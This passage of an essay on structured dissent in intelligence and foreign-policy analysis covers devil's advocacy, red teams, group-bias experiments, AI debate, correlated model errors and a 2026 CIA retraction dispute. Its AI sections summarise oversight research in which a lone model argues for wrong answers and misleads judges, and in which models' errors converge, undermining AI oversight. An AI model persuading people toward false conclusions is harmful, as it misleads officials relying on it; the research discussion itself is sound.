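*Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002) reviewed three decades of research and concluded that practices of this kind had improved policymaking and uncovered avoidable errors. But they are hard to evaluate, because governments applied them unevenly and because a president who welcomes argument may make better decisions for other reasons.

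### Devil's advocates and red teams

A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the group's view, whatever she believes. A red team attacks a judgment or plan, often by thinking as the adversary would. With enough time and access, it can look beyond the draft. A red team on the submarines could ask the handler about the agent's request for more money, or look up what the navy did last autumn. An agency can also have two teams draft options without seeing each other's lists, so that one team's omissions don't limit the other.

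American intelligence agencies tried to make such challenges routine after failing to predict the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. Their joint watch report of October 4 called a major war unlikely, and it began two days later. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) recounts how CIA Director William Colby then asked for an automatic challenge to the consensus. His staff took about a year to produce a proposal, and most of the managers they interviewed disliked the idea. Some said deadlines were too tight. Others said devil's advocates drift towards extreme positions because everyone knows they are playing a part. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a contrary view that the agencies had no basis for accepting.

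The staff also noticed that managers were most willing to accept the versions least likely to have an effect. Colby's effort ended without a decision, though Marchio thinks its lessons contributed to later efforts, such as the Red Cell created after the September 11 attacks.

Experiments partly support the managers' complaint about role-playing. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate, including one known to believe the position they were assigned to argue. People produced more and better solutions with the sincere dissenter than with any of the devil's advocates. An earlier study suggested that a devil's advocate mainly prompts people to think of more support for what they already believe.

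*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) is closer to government because it tested 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations. People tend to look for information that supports the option their group prefers. Real disagreement within the group reduced this habit more than an assigned devil's advocate did.

Assigned dissent is probably still better than none, though it can be slow. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) cites reviews in which assigned dissent improved group decisions. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate based their plans on better assumptions than groups using another form of structured debate, but took longer.

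Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also showed that sincere dissent can help even when the dissenter is wrong. They asked 135 three-person groups to choose the best of four job candidates. In most groups, each member had only part of the information, and that part made the best candidate look worse than the others.

| What members thought before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
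| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 7% |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 26% |
| They disagreed, and one was right | 62% |
| Everyone had all the information | 100% |

Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes instead of 15 and brought up more of what their members knew. A single dissenter helped about as much as three different opinions. An agency that needs a challenger should therefore first look for people who already doubt the draft, such as analysts at another agency who objected during coordination. The last row suggests that wider access to the file could help even more.

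### Group discussion and shared bias

Discussion works less well when everyone in the room has the same bias. Kertzer and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, ran three large experiments on biases that can push countries towards conflict. These included taking bigger risks to avoid a loss, the pattern behind the evacuation example, and disliking a proposal because the adversary had made it. Groups were as biased as individuals, whether they had a leader or decided as equals. Diverse groups were about as biased as groups of similar people and slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

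These findings are compatible with the hiring experiment, where members held different facts and could correct each other by sharing them. If ten advisers have all read that "400 people will die", they may have nothing to counter the wording with. The groups were not cabinets, and real advisers may have more to contribute, but a meeting is weak protection against a slanted paper if everyone prepares from the same one.

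### Whether AI can supply the opposing case

A model can write the case against a draft in seconds and faces no career risk for doing so. The best evidence that this could help comes from experiments in which two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. The table compares judges' accuracy without help, after hearing from one model, and after hearing from two. When judges heard from only one model, it argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

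| Subject and judges | One model | Two opposing models |
|---|---|---|
| Stories the judge couldn't read, human judges | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Stories the judge couldn't read, AI judges | 48% → 54% | 48% → 76% |
| Disputed COVID-19 claims, human judges | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Little-known technologies, human judges | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

The results on stories come from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They also found that as models became more persuasive, AI judges became less accurate when they heard from a single model, but more accurate when they heard two models debate.

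Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate on the COVID-19 claims. When a lone model wrongly contradicted people who had started with the right answer, only 49.3% of their final answers were right. Debate improved calibration, with a Brier score of 0.231 against 0.335 with a lone model. The higher, worse score is about what someone would get by picking probabilities at random.

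*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* has the most recent results and used a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, as the debater. Debate greatly improved the human judges' accuracy, but they began below 50%, partly because the researchers had deliberately balanced people with true and false general beliefs. After the debate they were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. A staff officer should therefore read the two cases herself instead of asking a third model which side won.

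The judges of stories may have done best because software marked which quotations really appeared in the text. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate helps less when the judge can read the passage, so part of the gain comes from debaters finding evidence. Debate could therefore help an official who never sees the file, but only if both models can search all of it and someone checks the quotations.

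An opposing case can also mislead. In experiments on conversations with models, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that true and false claims were equally persuasive when people were unsure, while people who were confident in the truth resisted false claims better. An official who is new to a crisis might therefore abandon a correct estimate after reading a strong case against it. She should see both cases together, with the evidence for each.

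An AI devil's advocate may also make it easier for people to object. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of a group said the AI made them feel less alone in disagreeing. Another doubted it was worth the extra effort if the decision ended up the same.

### Why two drafts may share a slant

If a staff officer asks one model for the case for war and the case for an exercise, the same training affects which reports it emphasizes in both drafts. Neither draft will mention a report that the tool never retrieved. Because the drafts disagree openly, she could easily assume that they cover everything.

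Using a second company's model helps less than one might expect. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 would mean errors that rise and fall together. If three forecasts have equally large errors with correlation r, averaging them leaves this share of the original error variance:

(1 + 2r) / 3.

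Consulting two more models removes two thirds of the error variance if the models' errors are unrelated, but only about 15% if the errors are correlated at r = 0.77.

The 0.77 figure probably overstates the models' shared slant, because Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome. Under this measure, two careful forecasters who both say 60% will both be 40 points too low if the event happens. But all three models also overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 points on average. Officials in Friedman's survey had a similar tendency, so a second model might reinforce an official's error instead of correcting it.

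Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models made more similar errors, as did models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors became more similar as the models became more capable.

Using a mix of models still has some value. In the experiments with AI judges, discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, while single-model panels did not improve. For a briefing, it would probably help more to have the second model work from a different search of the files and to assign the opposing case to a person who really holds that view.

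### The dispute over the CIA's 19 products

Any audit for slant needs an auditor whom both sides trust. The CIA's decision in February 2026 to retract or revise 19 intelligence products shows how hard it is to find one. According to the CIA, an internal review led by Deputy Director Michael Ellis agreed with the President's Intelligence Advisory Board that the products fell short of analytic standards and were not independent of political considerations.

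The CIA published redacted versions of three retracted reports, which covered women's role in white extremist violence, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic. They came from the Biden, Obama and first Trump administrations, according to Lyngaas (2026), *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards*. Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the decision and said that reports like these contained no intelligence. *CIA Promoted LGBT, Abortion to Muslims*, published by C-Fam, an advocacy group that supported the retractions, argued that the reports recommended policies and that the one on contraceptives relied mainly on groups that stood to receive the funding.

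Brian O'Neill, a former reviewer of the President's Daily Brief, read the same three reports and reached the opposite conclusion. In The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, he said the reports made clear judgments, cited their reporting and recommended no policy. He warned that analysts would learn to hedge and to avoid unwelcome conclusions. Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that political appointees should not decide which analysis is valid (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products*, 2026). The board's members include Devin Nunes, a former Republican congressman, and Katie Miller, who is married to a Trump adviser, according to The Signal's *CIA retracts intelligence reports, citing political bias* (2026).

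Part of this dispute is about where analysis ends and recommendation begins. Readers can disagree about which of the two a sentence on what would reduce extremist recruitment is. Outsiders can't settle the rest because the other 16 products are not public, and three examples don't show how the board treated the hundreds it reviewed. Even if the board was the wrong body to judge the three reports, they could still be weak.

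The dispute matters for AI because an agency could train a drafting model on its auditors' verdicts. If it used retracted products as bad examples and approved ones as good, the model would learn the auditors' preferences, whether or not they were fair. Random selection, published criteria and reviewers chosen by both parties would make the verdicts more credible. Hiding each report's date and author would also help, though reviewers might guess them from the subject. Calibration scores could test part of O'Neill's warning, since analysts who have started to hedge should become underconfident.

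### A crisis lasting hours

If officials have six hours to decide whether to send the destroyer, they can't organise a full round of multiple advocacy, but some checks take only minutes. Each adviser can privately write down a probability before reading the draft or hearing the others, perhaps after the two-minute calibration training. The custodian then asks the adviser whose estimate differs most from the draft to explain why.

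That person gets the file and half an hour to look for evidence against the key judgment, while another officer traces its sources. A model from a different developer can write the opposing case using a new search. If the two cases still conflict when time runs out, the official can look for a step she can reverse, such as preparing the ship without letting it sail.

A former head of CIA analysis, interviewed for Colby's proposal, thought a formal challenge was most useful when the less likely outcome would have very serious consequences. It is sensible to ration the effort this way, by challenging judgments that could start a war and letting forecasts about trade meetings pass.

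Officials need practice with AI briefing tools, including cases where the tools are wrong, before they depend on them. When Chivvis and Kavanagh offered experts an imaginary AI assistant in the middle of a Taiwan exercise, the experts immediately wanted to know how it worked before trusting its advice. One compared having AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, which suggests that junior staff might be reluctant to contradict it.

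The agency must also prepare in advance by naming the custodian, putting the second model on the classified network and getting its vendors to agree not to train on officials' approval. It needs a rule for keeping prompts and rejected drafts so that later auditors can see what the process selected. The red team needs clearances in advance too, because it can't challenge a briefing at midnight if it isn't already cleared to read the agent's reports behind it.
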